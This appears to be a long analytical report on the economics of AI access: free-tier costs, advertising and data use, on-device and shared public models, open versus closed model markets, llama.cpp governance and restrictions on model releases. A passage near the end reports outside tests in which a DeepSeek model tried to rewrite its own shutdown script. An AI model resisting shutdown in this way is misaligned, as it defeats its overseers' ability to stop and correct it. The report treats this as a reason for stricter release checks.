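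Serving an ordinary free user costs little. In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or between three and four per weekly user. Someone with four exchanges a day uses 120,000 tokens a month, which would cost 10 cents at Luna's API prices. For the 1.1 billion people who don't pay, that is about $1.4 billion a year, not much more than the ads were earning in August. OpenAI's own cost should be lower than the API price. Images, uploaded files and long reasoning cost more, which may be why OpenAI limits them and leaves everyday text unlimited.

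Investors cover the costs that other income does not. In February, OpenAI raised $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Digital Today (2026). The money also pays for training and data centres, and OpenAI's public figures don't show how much of it supports free users.

Google can pay for Gemini with revenue from its older businesses. Search and related services brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, they bring in about as much in a day and a half as ChatGPT earns from advertising in a year. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent, Alphabet, said its AI investments were driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years. If he is right, free AI can pay off for Google even if the Gemini app loses money.

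### What free and paying users get

The models in this table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of the end of October. The Go price is from the plan's American launch in January.

| ChatGPT plan | Price per month in the US | Models for chat | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna | May appear |
| Go | $8 | Luna | May appear |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol | None |
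| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Pro for difficult tasks | None |

OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about which Luna model free ChatGPT users have. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a move to the newer GPT-6 Luna from 8 October, but the *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna at the start of December.

Free users have the smallest model in the family. Through the API, GPT-6 Sol costs ten times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna per input token and about eight times as much per output token. GPT-6 Astra, which powers GPT-6 Pro, costs 40 to 50 times as much as Luna. Paying more also buys longer reasoning and higher limits on images, files and agents.

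OpenAI introduced unlimited text chats for free users in August, within weeks of cutting Luna's price by 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described the change as more chats with a weaker model. That may suit most people for everyday questions, and TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* concluded that many may not need to pay. Free users can also search the web, upload files, create images and try OpenAI's coding agent, within limits.

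The quality gap matters more for people who rely on the answers. A student who uses ChatGPT to check an essay can live with an occasional mistake, but a person trying to understand a court letter without a lawyer may not notice one. People with little money are more likely to need a free model for help like the latter.

### Advertisements and personal data

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, added eight more countries by mid-August, and had made the ads available in 89 countries by 21 October. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) presents them as a way to fund free and cheap access.

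Ads in ChatGPT appear below answers and are labelled. According to the October version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company's software chooses them based on the current conversation, the user's general location and language, and the advertiser's text and bid. If the user has personalisation switched on, the software can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads. With personalisation off, the user still sees ads that match the current chat. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, from August, OpenAI will ask people before it starts personalising their ads.

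Advertisers receive total views and clicks but not conversations, names or precise locations. OpenAI shows no ads to users it identifies as under 18, none in temporary chats, and none beside conversations about health or politics. These rules limit what advertisers learn about a person but not what OpenAI learns, and its software has to detect that a conversation is about someone's health to keep ads away from it.

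OpenAI also says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because the same question can produce a different answer each time.

Free ChatGPT users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image creation. Subscribers to the paid Go plan may also see ads. The cheapest plan without ads or reduced limits is Plus, at $240 a year. At the end of August, advertising was bringing OpenAI less than $1 a year per free user, an average that includes people in countries that had no ads yet.

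Free users also supply training data unless they opt out. Plus and Pro subscribers do too, so a personal subscription removes ads but doesn't change the training default. In October, OpenAI added a feature that lets people lock a chat behind a PIN. Locking a chat hides it from the ordinary history but doesn't change the training setting.

Meta began in December 2025 to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in regions such as the European Union. Google's 2025 terms for Gemini let human reviewers read some conversations, and Google kept saved chats for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. Someone who wants to tell a chatbot about a debt or an illness has to find and understand several settings first. A model on their own device would keep the text there by default.

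### Models that come with a device

Most local AI reaches the public as a feature of products people bought for other reasons. The table shows the makers' requirements in 2025, which newer versions of the same devices generally meet too.

| Built-in model | Devices that can run it | Typical jobs | What goes to a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | iPhone 15 Pro and iPhones released since; iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later | Summarising notifications, proofreading and rewriting text | Harder requests go to Apple's servers; ChatGPT receives a request only if the user agrees |
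| Gemini Nano on Android | Google's Pixel phones and Samsung's flagships, from the 2024 models on | Summarising recordings, suggesting replies | Anything typed into the Gemini app |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Computers with 22 GB of free storage and either a graphics chip with over 4 GB of memory or a processor with 16 GB | Summarising text for websites that request it | Whatever the website sends to its own server |
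| Windows on Copilot+ PCs | PCs with 16 GB of memory and a fast AI chip | Searching past activity on the screen, rewriting text | Questions to the Copilot assistant |

Product names don't show whether AI runs on a person's device or in the cloud. Google uses "Gemini" for both a small model on Pixel phones and a large one in its data centres, so a person who switches from the phone's recorder app to the Gemini app moves from local to hosted AI under the same brand. Microsoft's Copilot assistant runs in the cloud even on a Copilot+ PC. The simplest test is to switch off the internet connection and see which features still work.

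The device's maker chooses and updates the model and decides which requests leave the device. Users can usually switch the AI features off but cannot replace the model. Samsung has a setting that keeps AI processing on the phone, though it disables some features. Apple lets outside researchers inspect the software on the servers that handle its harder requests.

A built-in model saves its owner very little money. At Luna's prices, the casual user's chats would cost $19 over three years, and most people would otherwise have had them for free. The companies gain more, because the customer pays for the chip and the electricity. Since September 2025, Apple has let other companies' apps use its on-device model for free, so a small developer can offer summaries without paying for tokens.

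Built-in models offer the owner privacy, quick responses to small jobs and features that work offline, such as on an aeroplane. They are too small to replace a chatbot. In the Stanford-led study, a model of similar size running on an iPhone got most questions wrong. Those questions were demanding, and makers give the built-in models jobs such as shortening a message because they are far easier.

### Who goes without

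AI use rises with income, though the link is weaker than for paid access. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the global North, its grouping of richer countries, had used an AI tool in the previous six months, compared with about 14% in the global South. Poorer countries are adopting AI quickly from a low starting point, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse.

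Even in rich countries, few households pay for AI. Bisaha (2026), in *A handful of American households pay for AI*, puts the share in the United States at 3%, or about 4 million households. But OpenAI alone had more than 50 million consumer subscribers worldwide in February. Unless more than nine in ten of those subscribers live outside the United States, one of the two figures is very inaccurate. A household survey could easily miss subscriptions that an employer pays for or that a teenager bought through a phone.

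Many people in poor countries cannot afford a subscription. A $20 plan takes almost a week's income at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. That line is adjusted for purchasing power, so at market exchange rates the plan takes even longer to earn in most poor countries. OpenAI launched its Go plan in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and a few months later offered it there free for a year. Many people also have no bank card to pay with. In October 2026 OpenAI started accepting payment through MoMo, a Vietnamese phone wallet.

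A free plan solves the payment problem for anyone who is online. In 2024, 83% of people in towns and cities and 48% of people in rural areas used the internet, according to figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026). The ITU also estimated that mobile broadband covered about 96% of the world's population that year, while about a third of the population was offline. At least seven in eight of the people offline therefore had coverage but faced another obstacle, such as the price of a phone, the cost of data or not being able to read.

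Language is also a barrier. Developers train models mostly on text in widely spoken languages, and a sentence in a language such as Burmese or Amharic can need several times as many tokens as in English, so a phone that generates text slowly can take several times as long to write it. Apple Intelligence began in American English only, and the languages Apple added next were mostly major European and East Asian ones.

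Some AI services are not available in every country. OpenAI, for example, does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, Iran or China. People there can use other companies' chatbots, or download an open-weight model if they have a computer that can run it.

### The case for local models in development work

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) argues for putting more AI on local devices where the network is poor. It says this would let people with weak connections still use the service, let clinics and local governments keep working when the network fails, keep sensitive information in the building, and avoid running up a bill for frequent small requests.

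Cost is the weakest of the four. A field worker who asks 20 questions a day spends 52 cents a month on Luna. Google's Pixel 9a, one of the cheaper phones with a built-in language model, cost $499 when it came out in 2025 and ran only a reduced version. That price is more than five months' income for someone living on $3 a day, and the savings on tokens would take 80 years to cover it. The memory shortage makes it less likely that much cheaper phones will soon have enough memory.

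Saving mobile data is not a good reason to run a model locally either. At about four letters per token, 600,000 tokens a month are 2.4 megabytes of text. A 4-billion-parameter model takes up 2 GB, so downloading it once uses as much data as about 70 years of chats. An app sends more than the text itself, but even if it sends ten times as much, the download equals about seven years of use.

Lack of a connection is a much better argument for local models, because a person with no signal can't use a hosted model, however cheap it is. Sharing a phone also lowers the cost per person. If an agricultural adviser carries the $499 phone for three years and uses it to help 200 farmers, it costs 7 cents per farmer per month. The adviser can download the model in town and use it in the field without a connection. An organisation should also compare this with a searchable copy of the official guidance,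 which runs on almost any phone and returns only what the guidance contains.

UNDP's working examples each do one narrow job, for which a small model is enough, much like Cisco's log reader. None is a language model. PlantVillage Nuru recognises crop diseases from photographs on a phone without an internet connection. Rainforest Connection had placed solar-powered listening devices in forests in 22 countries by 2022 to raise the alarm about illegal activity. UNDP's author expects a mix of local and cloud models, and notes Google's warning that models of several gigabytes remain hard to deploy across varied small devices.

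Privacy is a good reason for a clinic or town hall to run a model on its own machine, provided someone there can maintain it. A rural clinic with no system administrator may leave the server open to the internet, as thousands of owners have, and expose the records it meant to protect.

### Models that people share

A library, university or government can host one model for many people, so they don't need to buy a graphics card or a new phone. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025. Anyone can download it, and the non-profit project Public AI offered it through a free chat page. Its developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, which commercial developers have little reason to prioritise.

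Running Apertus for a town would not be expensive. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the same as Llama 3.3 70B, which Pan and colleagues estimated could generate 190 tokens per second on one $15,000 card. Over three years, the card and its electricity come to about $460 a month. If people do a tenth of their daily chatting in the busiest hour, the card can serve about 500 casual users. It would need to store the model at fewer than 8 bits per parameter to leave memory for their conversations.

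The next table compares this with a larger service on the two rented H100 chips from Patil's tests. Those tests ran a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Staff time costs $50 an hour. The town uses ten hours a month, and the larger service has a full-time administrator.

| Service | Casual users | Computing per month | Staff per month | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus on one bought card | 500 | $460 | $500 | $1.92 |
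| Llama 3.1 8B on two rented chips, full | 28,600 | $10,190 | $8,000 | $0.64 |
| The same chips, mostly idle | 2,000 | $10,190 | $8,000 | $9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna through the API | 500 | $260 | $500 | $1.52 |

The town's model costs 40 cents more per user than buying tokens, a small premium for keeping residents' questions in a public building. The rented service is cheap only at full capacity. With 2,000 users, it costs more per person than a ChatGPT Go subscription, and its model is far weaker than Luna. A library that mainly wants to help people without a bank card would do better to buy hosted tokens and forward questions without the readers' names.

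Governments can also pay for hosted access directly. Estonia announced in 2025 that it would give about 20,000 secondary-school students AI tools, including a version of ChatGPT for education. This arrangement gives every student access to a strong model, but the provider can later change the price. A shared public model is harder to justify on cost alone, but it can serve speakers of a small language when no company has a commercial reason to do so.

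## Where the money and the control end up

When a small firm runs a model on its own graphics card, about 99% of what it spends goes to the retailer, Nvidia and Nvidia's suppliers, and the rest pays for electricity. A hosting company would charge far less, and only part of that would reach chip makers. Small-scale self-hosting therefore moves spending from AI companies to hardware companies.

This table shows where one dollar goes under three arrangements. The top row uses Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI keeps half of what its API customers pay.

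| How the customer gets the tokens | The company that made the model | Suppliers of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its owner's API | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Open model from another company that sells at cost | Nothing | $1 |
| Open model on the firm's own card | Nothing | 99 cents for the card, 1 cent for electricity |

The maker of an open model can host it too, as Moonshot does with Kimi, but it then competes with every other host. Nvidia earns money in all three rows, because it makes the home card and takes an estimated 80–90% of the revenue from data-centre AI chips, a figure that Lee and colleagues cite in their study of llama.cpp. Nobody in the table pays for the free software that runs open models.

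### Savings for people who never self-host

People who never download a model can still gain from open weights, because competing hosts sell access to the same model and closed companies risk losing customers to those hosts. Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) measures part of this gain using price and usage data from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1% of the market for models sold through APIs.

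In summer 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones. Up to 19 hosts sold the same open model, and models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Extra sellers did not lower the price of closed models. For example, all five services that sold Claude Sonnet 4 charged the same price.

Closed models still handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the money. Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers could have saved by switching. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that was cheaper than a given closed model and also scored higher on a benchmark. Where they found one, they moved all of the closed model's traffic to it. Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on difficult science questions and cost 18 cents per million tokens, while GPT-4.1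 scored 67% and cost $2. The median saving across four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement was 70.6% of spending. Nagle and Yue applied that share to an estimate of the whole API market in 2025:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

These are hosts' prices, so customers could have saved the money without buying any hardware.

The total saving is much less certain than the method used to estimate it. The estimate starts from a survey that put spending in the first half of 2025 at $8.6 billion, and it assumes that customers spent three times as much in the second half. If spending had stayed level, the saving would be about $12 billion. Other ways of sizing the market put the saving as high as $48 billion. Most of the saving would be a transfer from AI companies to their customers, since the new models still need chips and electricity.

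Nagle and Yue also estimated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more in 2025 if those models had not existed. The figure is low partly because few people used open models and partly because companies such as Google sold small closed models cheaply. They assumed that closed models' prices would have been the same without open models. They think open models probably keep those prices down, but they did not measure the effect.

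In 2026, open models seemed to hold down prices where they could do the same job as closed ones. OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its cheapest model, while cheap Chinese models were gaining customers. But it charged more for its best model in the autumn than in the spring, and customers who need the very best model have no open one to switch to.

### Why customers stayed with closed models

Some of the reasons Nagle and Yue suggest are sensible. Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability, as Pegatron found with GLM-5.2. Companies may also have built their software around one model's habits, or want a large provider they can hold responsible if something goes wrong.

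Other reasons are mistakes or inattention. Some customers do not know that a cheaper model exists, and some managers choose a famous supplier because nobody will blame them for it. Nagle and Yue also met people who believed that an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model would send their questions to China even when it ran on their own machines. They could not determine how much each reason mattered.

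Customers have since switched in large numbers, at least on OpenRouter. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open models at 69.1% of the platform's tokens in a 2026 snapshot. In July, the platform's six most popular models all came from Chinese companies, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so their behaviour may not predict what a bank or a hospital will do.

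Open models can process a large share of the tokens but receive a small share of the spending, as they did on Vercel's gateway. The AI newsletter Interconnects predicts that the leading closed companies will become an oligopoly like today's cloud providers, while open models will create more total value but spread it across many businesses. The spending figures so far fit the prediction about closed companies.

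### What users gain beyond what they pay

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it for AI tools in the United States. In March 2026 they asked about 2,000 adults whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one amount, drawn at random for each person from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

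That average was $124.50 a month. With 115.3 million adult users, the yearly total is:

$124.50 × 12 × 115.3 million = $172 billion

The newest figure, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* page, is $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users grew between March and July, but the average value per user fell slightly.

A minority of users account for much of the total. Half would have given up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, while 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, that 12% contributes $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them may value AI at much more than $500, which would make the total too low. People may also ask for more in a survey than they would accept in real life, which would make the total too high.

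Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with a forecast of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025. That forecast is now out of date, since OpenAI's 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026 would alone bring in $12 billion a year if each paid $20 a month. But American users still gain more than the companies collect from them, even if consumers worldwide now spend several times the forecast.

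Almost all of this gain comes from hosted services, because the survey question named ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The question was about losing every tool at once, so the answers cannot show how much of the gain depends on open models. People who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one. This may mean that most people could switch to a rival without losing much, which would limit what any one company can charge. A typical user who would give up AI for $11.48 is unlikely to pay $20 for it, so companies that want to make money from such people have to sell advertisements.

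### Who controls llama.cpp

Llama.cpp is free software for running models at home. Lee and colleagues studied the 7,681 code changes its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, using email addresses and GitHub profiles to work out each author's employer. Individuals wrote about 65% of the changes in the project's first quarters and about 30% by 2026. Company employees and the project's core team wrote most of the rest. In February 2026, the founder, Georgi Gerganov, and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models.

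Lee and colleagues argue that local AI shifts control to different companies. Users no longer depend on a provider's computers, but they depend on the companies that make their chips and distribute their models.

Nvidia is the main example among chip makers. Vulkan is a standard way to program graphics chips from any manufacturer. Nvidia's engineers wrote almost none of llama.cpp's Vulkan code until late 2024, but by 2026 they were writing about half of the changes to it. One of their additions works only on Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face is the example among distributors. Its engineers added the program that converts published weights into llama.cpp's format and the feature that downloads models directly from Hugging Face's site.

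The companies that make the models write little of the code that runs them. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families and found that the typical model maker had contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models. Model makers wrote only 6.7% of the changes to that code, while the core team wrote 34.4% and people with no known employer wrote 30.2%. Volunteers are therefore doing some of the work that makes very rich companies' products usable.

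The best argument that Hugging Face has not captured llama.cpp is that the software still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code. If Hugging Face began to neglect home users, other developers could continue from a copy, and existing copies would keep working. The converted model files also work from any disk or website. Nvidia's addition makes its own cards faster without stopping other companies' cards from working.

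A copy of llama.cpp would still run existing models, but it would need maintainers who understand the code to support new ones. Llama.cpp supported 104 model families by March 2026, and Chinese developers alone had added 16 in the previous two quarters. Copies do sometimes succeed. When the company behind Redis, a popular database, tightened its licence in March 2024, outside developers announced a free version called Valkey about a week later, with backing from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Large companies could do the same for llama.cpp if they needed it enough. Several of them, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, have also invested in Hugging Face, and as competitors they have reason to want it neutral. Hugging Face reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor.

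The falling share of individual contributors is weaker evidence than it looks, because individuals may be writing as much code as before while paid engineers write much more. Home users also get the paid engineers' work for free. A count of accepted changes does not show who decides which ones to accept. Hugging Face and a few maintainers do control which new models work soon after release and where beginners go to find them. Lee and colleagues suggest public funding for this kind of software, which would make it less dependent on one employer.

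### Power stations and personal computers

People who expect AI to stay in data centres often compare it to electricity. Early factories generated their own power, and most stopped once they could buy it from a grid. Haldar's *The case against local LLMs* argues that labour mattered more than control, because anyone who owns a machine has to look after it. It gives little data, but the effect of one hour of administration on a small firm's savings supports the point.

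Electricity and AI also both become cheaper when many people share a machine. A factory's own generator sat idle at night, while a power station could serve factories by day and homes in the evening. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company in the early twentieth century, offered low off-peak prices to keep the generators busy. OpenAI and Anthropic now halve their prices for jobs that can wait. AI could become even more centralised than electricity, because text is easier to move than power, some of which is lost along the wires.

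But electricity is the same whoever generates it, whereas one AI model can be much better than another. A power company also learns only how much a customer uses, while an AI host receives the customer's text. Some users therefore have reasons to keep their own machines that factories did not have. The switch to the grid was also never complete. Hospitals keep backup generators, and some paper mills still generate their own power because they need electricity and heat day and night. Like these mills, the companies that gain from owning chips have enough steady work to keep their equipment busy.

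Computing moved the other way. In the 1960s and 1970s, many people shared one large computer through terminals, and often paid for the time they used. Once chips became cheap, people bought their own computers and left them idle most of the day. In an essay on rented AI, Novaknown expects AI to move onto laptops in the same way.

AI has some of the same features. A laptop can run much better models than one with the same amount of memory could two years ago, and its owner doesn't pay per token. Phone makers already put small models on devices that people buy anyway, so the chip's idle hours cost the owner nothing extra.

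The comparison with personal computers fails for harder work. A letter typed on a personal computer was as good as one typed on a mainframe, but a large AI model usually writes better code than a small one. Memory also became far cheaper in the decades when personal computers spread, whereas in 2026 it became much more expensive. People later moved much of their email, photos and documents from their own computers to online services.

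Even when computing moved onto users' own machines, a few suppliers kept much of the profit. Microsoft and Intel, which made the operating system and processor for most personal computers, earned much higher margins than most of the companies that assembled them. If small models take over everyday tasks on phones and laptops, Apple, Google and Nvidia are well placed to keep much of the profit.

### Relying on companies that give models away

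Self-hosters can keep a downloaded model for as long as they like, but they need someone else, often a Chinese company, to train a better one. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released from January to July were adapted, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to a Tencent news service's summary of a Hugging Face report (腾讯科技, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026).

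*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used data from Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to model makers, so companies that give models away must be counting on later benefits. Nvidia and AMD published more new models in 2026 than any other organisation. Many of these models are tuned to the companies' own chips, and each download can help to sell hardware.

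Chinese developers have other motives. They have fewer chips than American companies, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* points out, so they gain from letting other people run their models. Wide use also brings improvements from outside developers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes a cycle in which more users produce more adapted versions, which attract more users. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that developers had built over 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen by March and over 170,000 by the end of November.

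These motives may not last. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) doubt that the business strategies behind the models are viable in the long term and see no guarantee that state support will continue. Open models may also depend on closed ones through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi argues that if Chinese companies distil closed models on a large scale, closed companies are paying for much of the open models' development. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude in October and added defences. If the defences work, open models could fall further behind.

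### How governments and developers could restrict releases

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls could cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, as China's commerce ministry explained in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

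| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a light version that runs on a customer's device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Has already made the technology public | Outside the controls |

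An automatic licence is a light requirement, but the ministry could later make it harder to get. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (*The Straits Times*, 2026) that Beijing is showing it could cut off the supply but is not doing so now. Webster had already noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi Jinping's July speech called for both openness and control. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

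Any tightening would hurt self-hosters and foreign hosts more than people who use a Chinese company's own service, since the controls do not cover API access. This weakens the argument that self-hosting protects against being cut off, because people would keep the models they already have but the next one may be available only as a service. The size threshold would not affect people who run models on a home computer, because models that large do not fit on one.

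DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December sorts models into three tiers for each of several risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best existing open one. A model that matches or beats it needs further analysis and approval, and one at the world frontier needs documented evidence of a safety margin. The extra checks therefore fall on the releases that would do most to close the gap with closed models.

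A practical reason to treat downloads more strictly is that someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the provider's safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in outside tests a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without those safeguards and 12% with them. DeepSeek therefore tests open-weight candidates without them and approves hosted and downloadable versions separately.

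American users could lose access through their own government too. Zhou found no general US ban on Chinese open models as of mid-October, but did find bans on government purchases.

If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, the existing ones would still work and hosts could still sell them. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model was nearly three months behind the best Chinese one in early December, so losing the Chinese models then would have set open models back by that much. The loss could grow, because many large American open models start from Chinese ones. Mistral's Large 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer show that Western companies would still publish some models, though they too have their own reasons for doing so.

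If new open models stopped coming out, a company with one narrow task would hardly notice for years, since a log reader like Cisco's does not need the newest base model. A team that uses coding agents would notice within months. Many people who have never downloaded a model would also notice, because an ageing open model puts less pressure on the price of a new closed one.
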